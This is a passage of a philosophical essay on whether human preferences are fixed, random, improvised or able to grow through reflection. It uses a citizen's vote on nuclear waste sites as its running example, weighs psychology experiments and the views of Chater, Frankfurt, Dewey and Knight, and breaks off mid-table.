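The argument from accidental origins begins with evolution. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks why people don't just want as many descendants as possible, given that natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of its genes. He answers that brains capable of grasping this aim evolved far too late. No ancestral animal could work out that a youngster who ate fat in the autumn would survive the winter, but animals that enjoyed fat did well anyway, as did those that enjoyed building nests or helping their siblings. When animals evolved the ability to plan ahead, they used it to get more of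 what they already enjoyed. As a result, people want sugar, status, Bach and happy children, even when these do nothing for their reproduction.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *On Evolved Values* (2021), likewise describes present human values as a "big mess of opaque habits and desires". He predicts that, with enough evolution, our descendants will know plainly that they value having more descendants, because a simple aim will guide them better in varied surroundings. If he is right, the citizen's concern for strangers in the year 12,000 may disappear before the waste does.

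"Accident" is a slightly misleading word here, because selection isn't random and our taste for sugar can be explained. But the explanation doesn't show that sugar is worth wanting, and if our ancestors had eaten a different diet, we would have different tastes.

This account doesn't explain how preferences change within a lifetime, since the citizen had the same genes on both voting days. One commenter on Hanson's post observes that human culture has varied far more widely than human genes, and much faster than evolution can explain. Anyone who thinks the citizen changed by accident must therefore identify an accident during the year, such as the lunches with geologists.

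In *More On Evolved Values*, Hanson partly retracts his prediction and offers a possible mechanism. He compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression, and suggests that people declare values largely to show which allies they stand with. The citizen's talk about remote generations might then mainly signal that she has joined the geologists. Hanson adds that people have less room to depart from their declared values when others can watch what they do, so a secret ballot would partly test his account. Praising Site B at lunch and then voting for A would support it. If she votes for B even in secret, the account would need a further assumption, perhaps that she has come to believe in the values she declares.

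Suppose all of a person's values began as accidents. Could she still refine them? A similar worry about beliefs is well known, and *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* quotes Hanson's version of it. Siblings inherit different genes by chance. If a gene made one sister more optimistic than another, she would have received it by chance, not because optimism was more appropriate in her case, and it would make her beliefs no more accurate than her sister's. Once she knows this, she has a reason to trust her optimism less.

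The worry applies to values only if there is something for them to get right. If some things are worth wanting whatever anybody thinks of them, the accidental origin of human wants is a reason to doubt that they include those things. (The philosopher Sharon Street instead uses evolution to argue against such independent facts.) If there are no such facts, values have nothing to get wrong. Either way, the origin of a person's values does not prevent her from refining them, which requires only a standard that she can endorse and a value that she can improve by it.

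Yudkowsky's own reply is that people have evolved tastes for novelty, complexity and elegance, and when they judge natural selection by these tastes, they find its single aim dull. He admits that the tastes came out of the same process and asks, "So what?" A critic could answer that a standard with no better origin than the thing it judges can't justify any judgment, so refinement only makes a set of accidental preferences more orderly. But every standard came from somewhere, including the critic's standard for what justifies a judgment. English developed without a plan, and a writer can still see that one English sentence is clearer than another and rewrite the worse one. The critic does have a point about where refinement leads, because people who began with different accidental preferences might reason just as well and still end up with different preferences.

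The citizen's old rule that people should clean up after themselves may well have begun among neighbours who could return a favour or hold a grudge. That origin would explain why she first applied it only to neighbours, but not why she later extended it to people who can do neither. She might have extended it because she looked for a difference between the two groups that would justify treating them differently and couldn't find one.

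### What chance leaves unexplained

Some changes of mind last, and expression noise alone is unlikely to explain them. If the citizen still leans towards A by one unit, the chance that such noise will make her vote for B in each of the next ten ballots is about two in a million. Even if she is indifferent, the chance is only one in 1,024. A noise theorist can instead propose that the scores themselves take small random steps over the years and stay wherever they land. This drift would produce lasting changes.

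Neither kind of chance, however, would move most people the same way. Of a thousand citizens who each lean towards A by one unit, expression noise will make about 197 vote for A and then B, and another 197 vote for B and then A, so the totals barely move. Independent random steps in people's scores have no common direction either. If 300 citizens who study the geology switch to B and only 50 switch to A, something other than chance is affecting their votes. Researchers who recruit only people who voted for A can easily mistake noise for an effect of studying, because about 27% will vote for B the next time anyway, and nobody can switch the other way to balance them. They need a comparison group that voted for A and didn't study. The political scientist Philip Converse and his successors looked for related patterns in surveys where the same people answered the same questions years apart.

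People also give reasons for their changes of mind. A noise theorist can say that the citizen switched at random and thought of the reasons afterwards, as people do sometimes. One could test this by removing a reason, for example by telling her, truthfully, that the geologists misread their samples and that the rock at A is as sound as the rock at B. If she goes back to A, her switch depended on what she believed about the rock, which a random fluctuation would not.

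Expression noise easily explains the two votes. Whether the citizen leans towards A or B by one unit, she had about a one-in-five chance of voting for A and then for B. If she leans towards B, her first vote was the slip. This is a serious problem for any theory of moral growth based on one person's single switch. A researcher could have tested the noise explanation by asking her about the sites every month, varying the wording so that she couldn't just repeat an answer she remembered. Noise would be a good explanation if her answers jumped between A and B all year, but a very poor one if she said A until the week she read about the people who might live downhill, and B every month after that.

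## The view that there are no stored preferences

On the flat view, the citizen has no steady score for any site. She made up an answer when she first voted, and she made up another a year later. The noise view assumes that she has a steady score and that her answers vary around it because of error, so asking her many times and averaging the answers could reveal it.

Chater, in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), makes this claim about beliefs and motives as well as preferences. He begins with Tolstoy's Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train. Readers asked whether she thought her son would be better off without her can answer at once and give reasons, though there is no fact to report because Tolstoy invented her. If Anna were real and had survived, she could answer just as quickly, and Chater suggests that she would be doing the same thing as the readers. He concludes that real people have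 no more hidden motives than fictional characters do.

Chater compares this to eyesight. In *Nick Chater's The Mind is Flat*, Collins describes an experiment in which a computer shows readers only the ten or fifteen characters around where they are looking and replaces the rest of the page with x's. The readers feel they see a whole page because words appear wherever they look. Preferences may seem to be stored for a similar reason, because an answer turns up whenever we ask ourselves for one. Collins quotes Chater as writing that "there are no risk preferences to measure". Chater says the same about how people weigh the present against the future and how much they care about others, and the citizen's vote depends on all three.

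Fluency alone shows only that people could be making up their answers. A novelist can describe an invented childhood as vividly as her own, but that doesn't mean she had no real childhood to describe. The case for the flat view therefore depends on experiments.

### The wrong photograph

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked for the person's reasons. In three of the fifteen pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. People noticed at once in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Including those who claimed afterwards to have noticed, the figure is no more than 26%. People were no better at noticing the switch when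 the two faces looked very different than when they looked similar.

Most people explained a choice they hadn't made. Raters who didn't know which choices were real found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some people cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that later interviews had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the switch but were afraid to mention it.

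Collins describes two further results that Chater uses. When experimenters secretly altered Swedish voters' answers to a political questionnaire, just under a quarter of the voters spotted and corrected the change, and most were happy to defend opinions they had not expressed. After people explain why they chose a face they didn't actually choose, they tend to pick that face when they choose again, so the invented reason seems to affect their later choices.

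These results are strong evidence that people can misreport their own reasons without knowing it, but weaker evidence that they had no preference to begin with. A person may have a real but slight preference between two strangers and forget it within seconds. In the photograph experiment, people given two seconds to decide favoured the same faces as people given unlimited time, so something fairly steady was guiding their choices. A few explanations also fitted the face the person had originally chosen, as when someone shown a solemn woman praised her smile. Johansson and colleagues accept that people can form specific intentions, and draw no conclusion about what causes the effect.

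### Two ways to ask about a bet

One bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Another offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, they pay almost the same. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students six pairs like this and asked which bet they would rather play. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite inconsistency was rare, and 144 students never showed it. The students rated their preferences just as strong in the pairs where they reversed themselves as in the others, so they were not indifferent between the bets.

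Could this be noise? Suppose each student has one ranking of the two bets and misreports it less than half the time, with mistakes equally likely in either direction. Whichever bet most students really prefer should then come out ahead under both methods. It didn't in any of the three experiments:

| Experiment | Chose the safer bet | Priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, selling prices | 51% | 12% |
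| 66 students, buying prices | 53% | 39% |
| 14 students, selling prices, real money | 57% | 30% |

The margins in the first column are small, but the gap between the columns is wide. Asking more students would not close it, because averaging removes only random error. If the method of asking biases everyone's answers in the same direction, even a thousand answers will converge on one ranking for choices and another for prices.

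Lichtenstein and Slovic think people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, whereas people choosing between bets have no such starting point. Their second experiment supports this. When the long shot's prize was larger relative to the safer bet's, more people priced the long shot above the safer bet, but no more people chose it. The size of the possible losses changed choices but not prices.

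A defender of stored preferences can reply that the students' choices may have shown their real preferences and that their prices were mistakes. In the first experiment they asked, on average, $3.56 more for the long shots than the bets would pay, and anyone who valued long shots that much would have chosen them. This seems a fair answer for these bets, where arithmetic provides an independent check. It is much less clear what could serve as a check when the citizen weighs public money against the drinking water of people in the year 12,000.

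### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

An experiment with business students suggests that consistent answers aren't necessarily good evidence of a stored preference. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked 55 students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, so their relative valuations were consistent even though an arbitrary number influenced how much they offered.

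People might not have known how good the keyboard was, so the same researchers tested something people could try in full beforehand. They played students a thirty-second shriek, then asked some whether they would hypothetically hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. The students then named the least they would accept to hear it for ten, thirty or sixty seconds. Those who had been given the higher figure asked for about 60 cents on average, and the others for about 40. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, and the gap had not closed after nine rounds.

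Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with only a range of acceptable prices. Someone whose range for an ordinary wine is $5 to $30 could say yes or no when asked whether she would pay $25. If she says yes, her answer becomes a precedent, and she will pay more than $25 for a better wine. In another experiment, students considered three anchor prices, each for listening to a different noise. Those who saw 10, 50 and then 90 cents asked for 45 cents at the end, while those who saw the reverse order asked for 63. The first answer carried more weight than the latest anchor, which should have pulled the two groups the other way.

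How far this undermines stored preferences depends on which judgments the anchor can change. It did not affect how students ranked the shrieking noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream. They may have had a stable dislike of the noise without having a price for it. But in one experiment that involved no money, subjects compared the noise with drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade, after a first question that mentioned either one minute of noise or three. Those who were asked about one minute would put up with an average of 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink, and those who were asked about three minutes would put up with 162. A typical member of the first group would therefore choose the drink over two minutes of noise, while a typical member of the second would choose the noise.

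Researchers disagree about how reliably anchors affect preferences. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, note that anchors robustly shift factual estimates, but that studies of preferences have given inconsistent results. When the economists Maniadis, Tufano and List reported that they had failed to replicate the original finding, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, replied that the new results were entirely consistent with it. The experiments are better evidence that a first question can shape a valuation than that it usually does.

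### Which question comes first

Query theory, which Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan developed, describes how people could construct a preference when they need one. It offers an explanation for the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices in the coffee mug example above, which economists usually explain by saying that people hate to lose what they own. According to query theory, a person who has to name a price asks herself questions one at a time, such as "Why would I want this mug?" and "Why would I be better off without it?" The first question gets more answers, partly because her attention is limited and partly because the reasons she has just thought of make opposing ones harder to recall. She then bases her price on whatever has come to mind.

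Sellers tend to think first of reasons to keep the mug, and buyers of reasons to keep their money. A seller might therefore list more good things about the mug than a buyer would, and fewer bad ones, though either might have produced the other's list by starting with the other's reasons. When experimenters made people consider the reasons in the reverse of their usual order, the gap between selling and buying prices shrank or disappeared.

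The citizen might likewise begin by asking "What would we save by choosing A?" or "Who could a leak harm?", and her vote could depend on which question she asks first. But query theory doesn't require a flat mind. To answer her questions she has to retrieve something, which might include lasting concerns for both taxpayers and strangers. The order of the questions would then determine which of these concerns influence her vote, but it wouldn't create them.

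### Another meaning of "flat"

"Flat" can also mean that a person has many stored preferences, all on one level, so that none is about another or governs another. A smoker would want a cigarette and want to be healthy, and he would act on the stronger want. His apparent wish not to crave cigarettes would really be just a want for a more comfortable future. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, by contrast, gives desires about desires a special role.

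None of the experiments above tests this second claim. Switching a photograph tests whether a person keeps track of what she wants, not whether some of her wants control others. A test of the single-level picture would have to show whether the smoker's wish to be rid of his craving changes its effect on him in ways his fear of illness doesn't explain. The two claims are also independent. Someone with many stored wants could have no attitude to any of them, and someone who makes up her preferences on the spot could form an opinion about her own desires as easily as about a repository. The growth view has to reject both claims, because it requires preferences that last and a way for a person to judge one of them by another.

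### What the experiments leave standing

People who drink coffee every morning for thirty years don't seem to decide afresh each time, and few of them would praise the flavour if somebody handed them tea instead. We would expect people to have no settled preferences about strangers' faces, unfamiliar gambles or shrieks played through headphones, so it would be rash to conclude from these cases that a father has no settled preference for his children to be happy rather than miserable.

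Collins admires the book but complains that Chater barely looked for hidden depths before declaring that there were none. He also notes that two of the experiments Chater relies on failed when other researchers repeated them. In one, a small American flag in the corner of a survey had supposedly shifted people's political attitudes for eight months. Collins's main objection comes from genetics. Risk-taking, patience and political leanings are all partly heritable, and identical twins resemble each other in them even when they grow up apart. This resemblance is hard to explain if people improvise their answers with nothing beneath them.

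Chater could reply that genes might make both twins nervous, so that both improvise cautious answers, although neither has a stored view about risk. This is possible, but he would then be conceding that something lasting in each twin influences what they choose. Bekinschtein (2018), in a review that shares the book's title, draws the same conclusion from the fact that an individual's decisions are systematic. He suggests that desires are memories that change over time and bias our choices as we make them.

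### Judges and precedents

Chater thinks people draw on their past when they improvise. He compares the mind to a judge who decides each new case by consulting and reinterpreting earlier ones, so that a person's thoughts and actions fit together as well as possible. According to Warwick Business School's *New book from Nick Chater argues there is no 'inner self'*, he thinks personality is like a tradition. Traditions can develop, as when a court that has made people pay for smoke that drifts next door later applies the ruling to smoke that drifts across a county.

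In *Out with folk psychology, in with what?*, Blackmore and Troscianko (2018) welcome Chater's attack on hidden motives but think that in the second half of his book "the depths creep right back in". They cite his images of thoughts as water that cuts its channels deeper and of people as corals that build up in layers. Chater can answer that, just as a riverbed directs water to the sea without containing a map, memory traces might lead the citizen to Site B without including any ranking of sites.

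A preference may not need to take the form of a ranking in the mind. Guala, in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different underlying causes. On this view, memory traces could be enough. If they reliably lead the citizen to favour B, whether to call them a preference or a channel is largely a dispute about words. The remaining factual question is how reliable this effect is when somebody changes the wording, order or method of asking. People's answers are very stable when they choose keyboards over trackballs, but hardly stable at all when they price a keyboard. This fits the conclusion of *Distinguishing Underlying, Inferred, and Expressed Preferences, Attitudes, and Beliefs* that people construct many, but not all, of the states that govern their behaviour.

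Conscious Entities' *Flat thinking* (2018) objects that precedents are useless without principles that determine when they apply. For example, the citizen could compare burying nuclear waste to leaving litter for a neighbour or to taking out insurance. Chater's best reply is probably his account of chess, summarised by Collins, in which a grandmaster sees that a position resembles earlier ones without consulting a rule. In the same way, the citizen might see a stranger in the year 12,000 as another neighbour. But a lasting tendency to see strangers that way would shape the citizen's choices much as a value would.

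So on Chater's account, something can still change and accumulate, but this doesn't show that it can improve. In the anchoring experiments, an irrelevant number strongly influenced students' first answers, and the students spread that influence to new cases by making their later answers fit the first. To refine her values, a person must sometimes be able to overrule an early precedent because she finds it unjustified, as judges do. The comparison with judges allows this, but she would need some aim besides consistency with her past choices.

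### An improvised vote

On the flat view, the citizen built her first answer around the first thing she thought of, which was that A was cheaper. Her vote did not express a settled concern for taxpayers. A year later she thought first of the people downhill and built a different answer. If she says she always cared about them, she is interpreting her past the way a reader interprets Anna's.

This is more plausible for her than for the coffee drinker. She may always have preferred clean water to poisoned water and cheap projects to expensive ones, much as the students preferred keyboards to trackballs. But the vote depended on how much of one to give up for the other, and the anchors most easily moved people's rates of exchange. She had probably never set such a rate before. The flat view could therefore be right about her first vote but wrong about her second, if a year of thinking had given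 her a rate she would keep however the question was worded.

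## The argument that preferences grow

The citizen may have first voted without a settled view of how much public money is worth spending to keep water clean in the year 12,000, and may then have formed one over a year of thinking. On the growth view, people acquire and revise basic wants like this throughout their lives. The Chicago economist Frank Knight defended a version of this view half a century before Stigler and Becker compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains. In *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation*, Knight (1922) wrote that people chiefly want "more, and better wants", rather than satisfaction of the wants they already have.

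The argument for the growth view has five premises:

1. What a person prefers depends on the state of the world, including her circumstances and what she knows.
2. It also depends on the preferences she already has, including her second-order preferences.
3. Her preferences can be about remote future states, including what she and others will value then.
4. When she acts and reflects on her preferences, she changes the world and her knowledge, and these in turn change her preferences.
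5. Some of the resulting changes are refinements.

The premises have to be true of fundamental preferences, because Stigler and Becker could accept almost all of them about derived ones. The first four premises also don't establish the last. A man who slowly picks up his neighbours' prejudices has preferences that depend on his circumstances and earlier preferences, but he hasn't refined them.

### Situations nobody has considered

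Fixed-view theorists say that circumstances affect only derived preferences, as rain affects the wish for an umbrella. Defenders of the growth view answer with an argument from *open-endedness*. The world is far larger than anything a human mind can represent, so people don't start life with an attitude towards every situation they might face. Sooner or later they meet one they have never considered, and they have to form an attitude towards it in order to act. Spacesuits, for example, made people ask whether humanity should settle other planets and what it should give up to do so. Artificial wombs, if anyone builds them, will raise similar questions about parenthood.

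The obvious reply is that the value was latent: the person held it all along, and the new situation brought it out. The growth theorist will ask whether a different value could have emerged. Suppose a child hates violence of every kind. She might grow up to be a pacifist, or she might come to support a powerful state because it keeps the peace. If both were open to her, her childhood feeling didn't settle which she would become. If only one was open to her but nobody could have known which, then nobody could have used the latent value to predict her adult view.

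This example is weaker than it looks, because the two adults might both want as little violence as possible and disagree only about how to achieve it. The example is stronger if they agree about all the facts, but one of them won't hit a man even to stop him hitting two other people, and the other will. A child's hatred of violence is consistent with either attitude. A fixed-view theorist could still say that both adults always wanted something more abstract, such as a clear conscience, but one can always find a want abstract enough to fit both. Someone who discovers poetry at forty may have wanted pleasure all along, but knowing this wouldn't have helped anyone predict that he would take to poetry and not to jazz.

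A better reply is that a short rule such as "the fewer people poisoned, the better" already covers many new situations. But the growth view requires only some gaps, and this rule leaves a large one, since it doesn't determine how much the citizen should pay to prevent a poisoning. Still, the argument from open-endedness doesn't show that people revise wants they already have, because filling a gap adds a preference but can leave all the old ones unchanged.

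### Wanting to want

People might revise a want because they would rather not have it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described such cases in a 1971 paper, and course notes from Pomona College explain his terms. Frankfurt calls a desire to do something a first-order desire. People can want to have such a desire, and they can also want it to move them to act, which he calls a *second-order volition*. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who wants to feel his patients' craving for a drug in order to understand it, but doesn't want to take the drug.

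Frankfurt then compares two addicts, each of whom can have conflicting desires about the drug. The unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to win. The other has never considered which desire he would rather act on, and Frankfurt calls him a *wanton*, along with animals, young children and some other adults. Frankfurt was writing about free will, not how preferences grow, but the unwilling addict has a reason to change himself, perhaps by getting treatment or moving away from his dealer. If this works, his later first-order desires will depend partly on his earlier second-order ones.

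If all wants are on one level, the addict just has two conflicting wants, and the citizen would already give remote people more weight if she wholeheartedly wanted to. That may be right about a wish to change one's values in a particular direction, but people also have preferences about how their values change. The citizen may want to value whatever she would value after long thought, but not whatever a hypnotist might suggest. She doesn't know where long thought would lead, so this preference can't simply be one of two competing wants about the repository.

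Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, gives such attitudes a mathematical form. In Ji's model, the value of choosing option x from a menu A is

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)).

Here v scores options by the preference the person thinks he should ideally have, and r(A) is the option on the menu he uses as a reference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alcoholic's ideal preference gives coffee 3 and beer 1. If he judges himself against the least ideal drink on the menu, choosing coffee scores 2, which is something like pride, and choosing beer scores 0. If he judges himself against the most ideal drink, coffee scores 0 and beer scores −2, which is more like guilt. He can then never do better than someone with no choice, so he may want the bar to stop serving beer.

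The model shows that a person can consistently rank his own possible preferences, but not how this ranking changes what he wants later. Ji also counts someone as preferring a preference if he would rather *behave* as though he had it. A man who orders coffee while craving beer meets this condition, but the smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes wants to lose the craving itself.

Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* describes two more serious problems for Frankfurt. The first is that Frankfurt seems to give higher-order desires more authority without explaining why they deserve it, which one critic calls "glaring favouritism with respect to the higher parts of the soul". The second, which the philosopher Gary Watson pointed out in 1975, is that if a first-order desire needs the backing of a second-order one, the second-order desire seems to need the backing of a third,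 and so on without end. A person may get tired of asking and stop, but that doesn't explain why the last desire needs no backing.

These problems don't affect the growth view for now, because its second premise requires only that second-order preferences have some influence, whatever their authority. First-order preferences can also influence second-order ones. According to *It's Easy Being Free*, a person whose desires conflict may sometimes do better to revise her second-order volitions than her first-order ones. For example, someone brought up to think dancing sinful might wish he didn't enjoy it, then realize that it harms nobody and stop disapproving. So second-order preferences can grow too. But anyone who calls the result an improvement must explain why the person was right to keep one preference and give up the other.

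### Caring about what others will value

People can have preferences about a world they will never experience, as Scheffler's asteroid example suggests, including preferences about what its inhabitants value. A mother may want her children to stay kind after she dies. The citizen may want the people of the year 12,000 to believe that leaving poison for others is wrong.

Here too she can have meaningful preferences about means, even if she can't know much about those people. Hardly anyone in Socrates' Athens would have predicted universal suffrage, and ten thousand years is about four times as long as the time since then. She can still hope that people in the valley will form their values through argument rather than propaganda, whatever those values turn out to be. This hope is vague, but it ranks some futures above others.

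A more damaging suspicion is that preferences of this kind are only talk. In a remark that McDonald quotes, the philosopher John Dewey judged how much people value an end by the trouble they take over the means of reaching it, not by what they say about it. By this test, the citizen's year of reading and her vote for the more expensive site are better evidence of what she values than anything she says at lunch. Even if she had failed the test, her tastes in music and friends might still grow. The growth view needs preferences of this kind to be more than talk only when it extends its account to the remote future.

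### Changing an end while working out the means

Dewey thought that people revise what they want as they work out how to get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates his account with a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. She considers jumping, then looks for a log to walk across. The only log long enough is narrow at one end, she has poor balance, and a hungry-looking bear is on the other side. After working out what reaching the lake would involve, she no longer wants to go. Dewey argued in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that it is irrational to treat an end as fixed before finding out what achieving it would require and what it would lead to.

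He thought that wants develop like this from infancy. A hungry newborn first cries without any aim, finds that crying brings food, and then cries to get it. Parents who respond to some cries and ignore others shape what the child wants as well as how it tries to get it. Adults can develop their wants more deliberately, by treating value judgments as hypotheses. Someone who gets stomach aches from ice cream might predict that she would like a lactose-free brand as much and find pills a nuisance. She tests this by trying the new brand, and if she is right, she comes to want it instead.

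The standard objection is that Dewey describes only how people revise their means. The walker presumably wanted to avoid injury all along, and learned that going to the lake would put her at risk. A critic can add that Dewey confuses a goal with the plan for reaching it, since the log was part of the walker's plan but not something she wanted.

Dewey accepted that deliberation has to take some likes and dislikes for granted. The walker doesn't question her fear of injury while she is looking at the ditch. She may question it another day, perhaps after missing many lakes, while taking something else for granted. On this account, any want can eventually be revised, so fundamental preferences could change, but this doesn't show that they actually change.

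Dewey also argued that people decide how much weight to give their wants as they deliberate. Suppose a man who usually buys cheap, durable suits now needs one for interviews for a much better-paid job. His old priorities may not suit the new situation, so he has to work out how much style matters this time. A fixed-view theorist can easily answer that he wants the job and thinks a stylish suit will help him get it. It is harder for the fixed view to explain why he still cares more about style after he has the job, though perhaps he always liked stylish clothes and couldn't afford them. Dewey claims that deliberation made him notice what was good about the stylish suit, and that he came to prize it for those features. If he came to like style merely from wearing the suit, that would be drift and wouldn't help the growth view much.

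The example of the citizen supports Dewey better than the example of the man with the suit. The man can judge how much style is worth from his desire for the job, but the citizen may have no further desire from which to judge how much public money to spend on a stranger's well. If so, she has to decide for herself how much weight to give the well.

Acting on preferences can also change the world in ways that produce new preferences, and not always good ones. Knight quotes the economist J. M. Clark, who observed that in a single business "one department furnishes the desires which the other departments are to satisfy". Stigler and Becker would say that the advertising department only changes what buyers believe. But even if Clark is right, his example shows only that wants change, not that they improve.

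### Better wants

Knight thought that people try to improve their wants. He observed that they leave comfortable lives to hunt lions or look for the North Pole, and that nobody would agree to live in a utopia where everything ran smoothly. A chess player acts as if nothing mattered more than capturing his opponent's pieces, though he knows this isn't his final aim. Knight believed most human ends are provisional like this, and that people pursue them while looking ahead to further, better wants. The University of Richmond's *Knight on Authority and Leadership* (2020) gives the example of people who want to quit smoking, and adds that "better" here means better by each person's own definition.

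Knight presented this as a plain fact about how ordinary people see their own wants, but he supported it with anecdotes and a reference to Faust. A constant taste for novelty would also explain why someone goes to the North Pole. Some of Knight's phrases even fit the view that preferences are fixed. Econlib (2013) quotes him as writing that we strive "to find our real wants, more than to get what we want", which implies that those wants already exist. He is clearer in his 1922 essay, where he writes that wants change and grow by their own nature.

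He also stated the best objection to the idea that some of these changes are refinements. A person needs a standard to criticise an end, but that standard can only be another end, which she also has to take as given. She can therefore only notice that two of her ends conflict and decide which to sacrifice, and this is ordinary economic calculation.

Knight replied that people judge values much as critics judge novels. The only rule is to use good judgment, yet some judgments are better than others. He quoted a definition by a Professor Tufts, in which something is good if good people choose it on reflection, and people are good if they choose the good. Knight conceded that this kind of answer is "intellectually unsatisfactory". He was right, because the definition is circular and people with terrible values could use it to approve of one another.

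Dewey compares a novice with a connoisseur. Both may like the same wine, but the connoisseur can say what she likes about it. She has also tried enough wines to be fairly sure that nothing more she could learn about this one would put her off it. Her preference is better supported than the novice's, and she can see this without appealing to a standard outside her wants. She tests one want against her others and against what happens when she acts on it, and she can test those others later. Dewey thought this testing never finishes, so he refused to define the good as whatever a person would want once she knew everything.

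A cruel person could presumably refine a taste for cruelty by the same method. This is a good reason not to equate refinement with moral progress, but it doesn't refute the premise, which requires only a standard that the person herself can endorse. Some philosophers, such as Agnes Callard, make the stronger claim that people can rationally work towards values they only half understand.

### Four rules for the next step

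The disagreements among the four views are easier to see if we write each view as a rule for getting from one round of reflection to the next. The rules and numbers here are invented for illustration. Let P be the citizen's fundamental preferences, S the state of the world, K her understanding of it, and P′ her preferences after the next round.

| View | Her next preferences | What determines her choice |
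|---|---|---|
| Fixed | P′ = P | P, S and K |
| Noise | P′ = P, or P plus a random step | P, S and K, plus a random error |
| Flat | There is no P | The wording, what comes to mind and her earlier answers |
| Growth | P′ = G(P, S, K) | P, S and K |

On the growth view, S and K also depend on her earlier preferences, since she decides what to vote for and what to read. The fixed view can allow this too, so the disagreement is about G. If G always returned the preferences she already had, the growth view would become the fixed view. G is a way of acquiring preferences, and having it is different from already having those preferences, just as a baby who could learn either Finnish or Swahili doesn't already speak both. This is an objection to a fixed-view theorist who says that G itself is what the person has wanted all along. The formula also doesn't distinguish refinement from other kinds of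 change, since some version of G would describe brainwashing.

Two versions of G lead to very different results. Let w be the weight the citizen gives to remote outcomes, where 0 means that she ignores them and 1 means that she counts them as much as present ones. We can hold the world and her understanding constant, so that only her existing preferences affect the next step. Suppose first that

w′ = 0.1 + 0.75w.

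In each round she keeps three quarters of her old weight and adds 0.1. The weight stops changing when w = 0.1 + 0.75w, which gives w = 0.4. Each round removes a quarter of the remaining distance, so her weight converges on 0.4 wherever it starts.

Suppose instead that w′ is the average of w and a target, which is 0.1 if w is below 0.5 and 0.9 otherwise. Someone who starts at 0.4 moves to 0.25 and then towards 0.1, while someone who starts at 0.6 moves to 0.75 and then towards 0.9.

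| Round | First rule, from 0 | First rule, from 1 | Averaging rule, from 0.4 | Averaging rule, from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.850 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.175 | 0.738 | 0.175 | 0.825 |
| 3 | 0.231 | 0.653 | 0.138 | 0.863 |
| 10 | 0.377 | 0.434 | 0.100 | 0.900 |

Under the first rule, a person's original values eventually make no difference, and her circumstances and understanding determine where she ends up. If better understanding raised the amount she adds each round from 0.1 to 0.15, she would converge on 0.6 instead. The averaging rule is *path dependent*, so where a person ends up depends on where she started or on the order of the steps. Something like it could happen if people who already cared about the future looked for books and friends that made them care more, while everyone else avoided such books and friends. Algebra can't show which rule human reflection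 follows, or whether 0.4 is a better weight than 0.9.

### How the citizen changed

Suppose Site B costs 3 units more than Site A, and the citizen would count the leak at A as a loss of 10 units if she gave remote people full weight. She then votes for B whenever w is above 0.3. If she starts at 0 and follows the first rule, she favours A for four rounds and switches to B in the fifth, when w reaches 0.305, even though her estimate of the leak hasn't changed. If she starts at 0.4 and follows the averaging rule, she favours B at first and A one round later. So the growth view doesn't imply that reflection makes people care more about the future.

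On the growth view, her old rule about cleaning up after oneself gave her a reason to spend a year reading about where the waste might go. Her reading led her to ask whether strangers living downhill in ten thousand years counted, which the rule didn't settle. She found no good reason to leave them out, so she extended the rule to them. The extended rule then led her to want new things, such as a warning that people could understand without knowing any present language.

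A fixed-view theorist will say that she only learned who was downhill. To test this, one could give two groups of voters the same facts about the geology and the people in the valley, then ask only one group to look for a reason why those people should count for less than neighbours. If information explains the change, both groups should vote alike. If the group that looked for a reason votes for B more often, and still does months later when the question is worded differently, then thinking about the facts has changed their votes in a way that learning the facts did not. The fixed-view theorist could reply that the exercise made them better at applying a value they already had. He would then have to explain why that value had to include strangers in the year 12,000, when the original rule could just as easily have covered only neighbours.

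## How a new consideration can change a preference

Writing the citizen's next preferences as G(P, S, K) doesn't describe the process that produces them. Philosophers and economists have built several formal models of what might happen in a single step. In each model, only one thing about the person changes: the reasons she counts, the outcomes she can imagine, her ranking of the options, or her scores for them.

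### When a reason starts to count

A person's preference may change because she has begun to count something she used to ignore. Dietrich and List (2013) develop this idea in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*. They define a *motivating reason* as a proposition, such as "this site is cheap", that can affect how she ranks the options it is true of. Only some propositions motivate her at any given time. She compares two options by the motivating reasons true of each, using a *weighing relation* that ranks the possible bundles of reasons.

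In the simplest case, each reason has a weight and she adds up the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "this site is cheap" has a weight of 1 and "this site will harm people in the distant future" has a weight of −2. Suppose also that A is certain to leak, so that she can ignore probabilities. Both propositions are then true of A, and neither is true of B.

| What motivates her | Site A | Site B | She prefers |
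|---|---|---|---|
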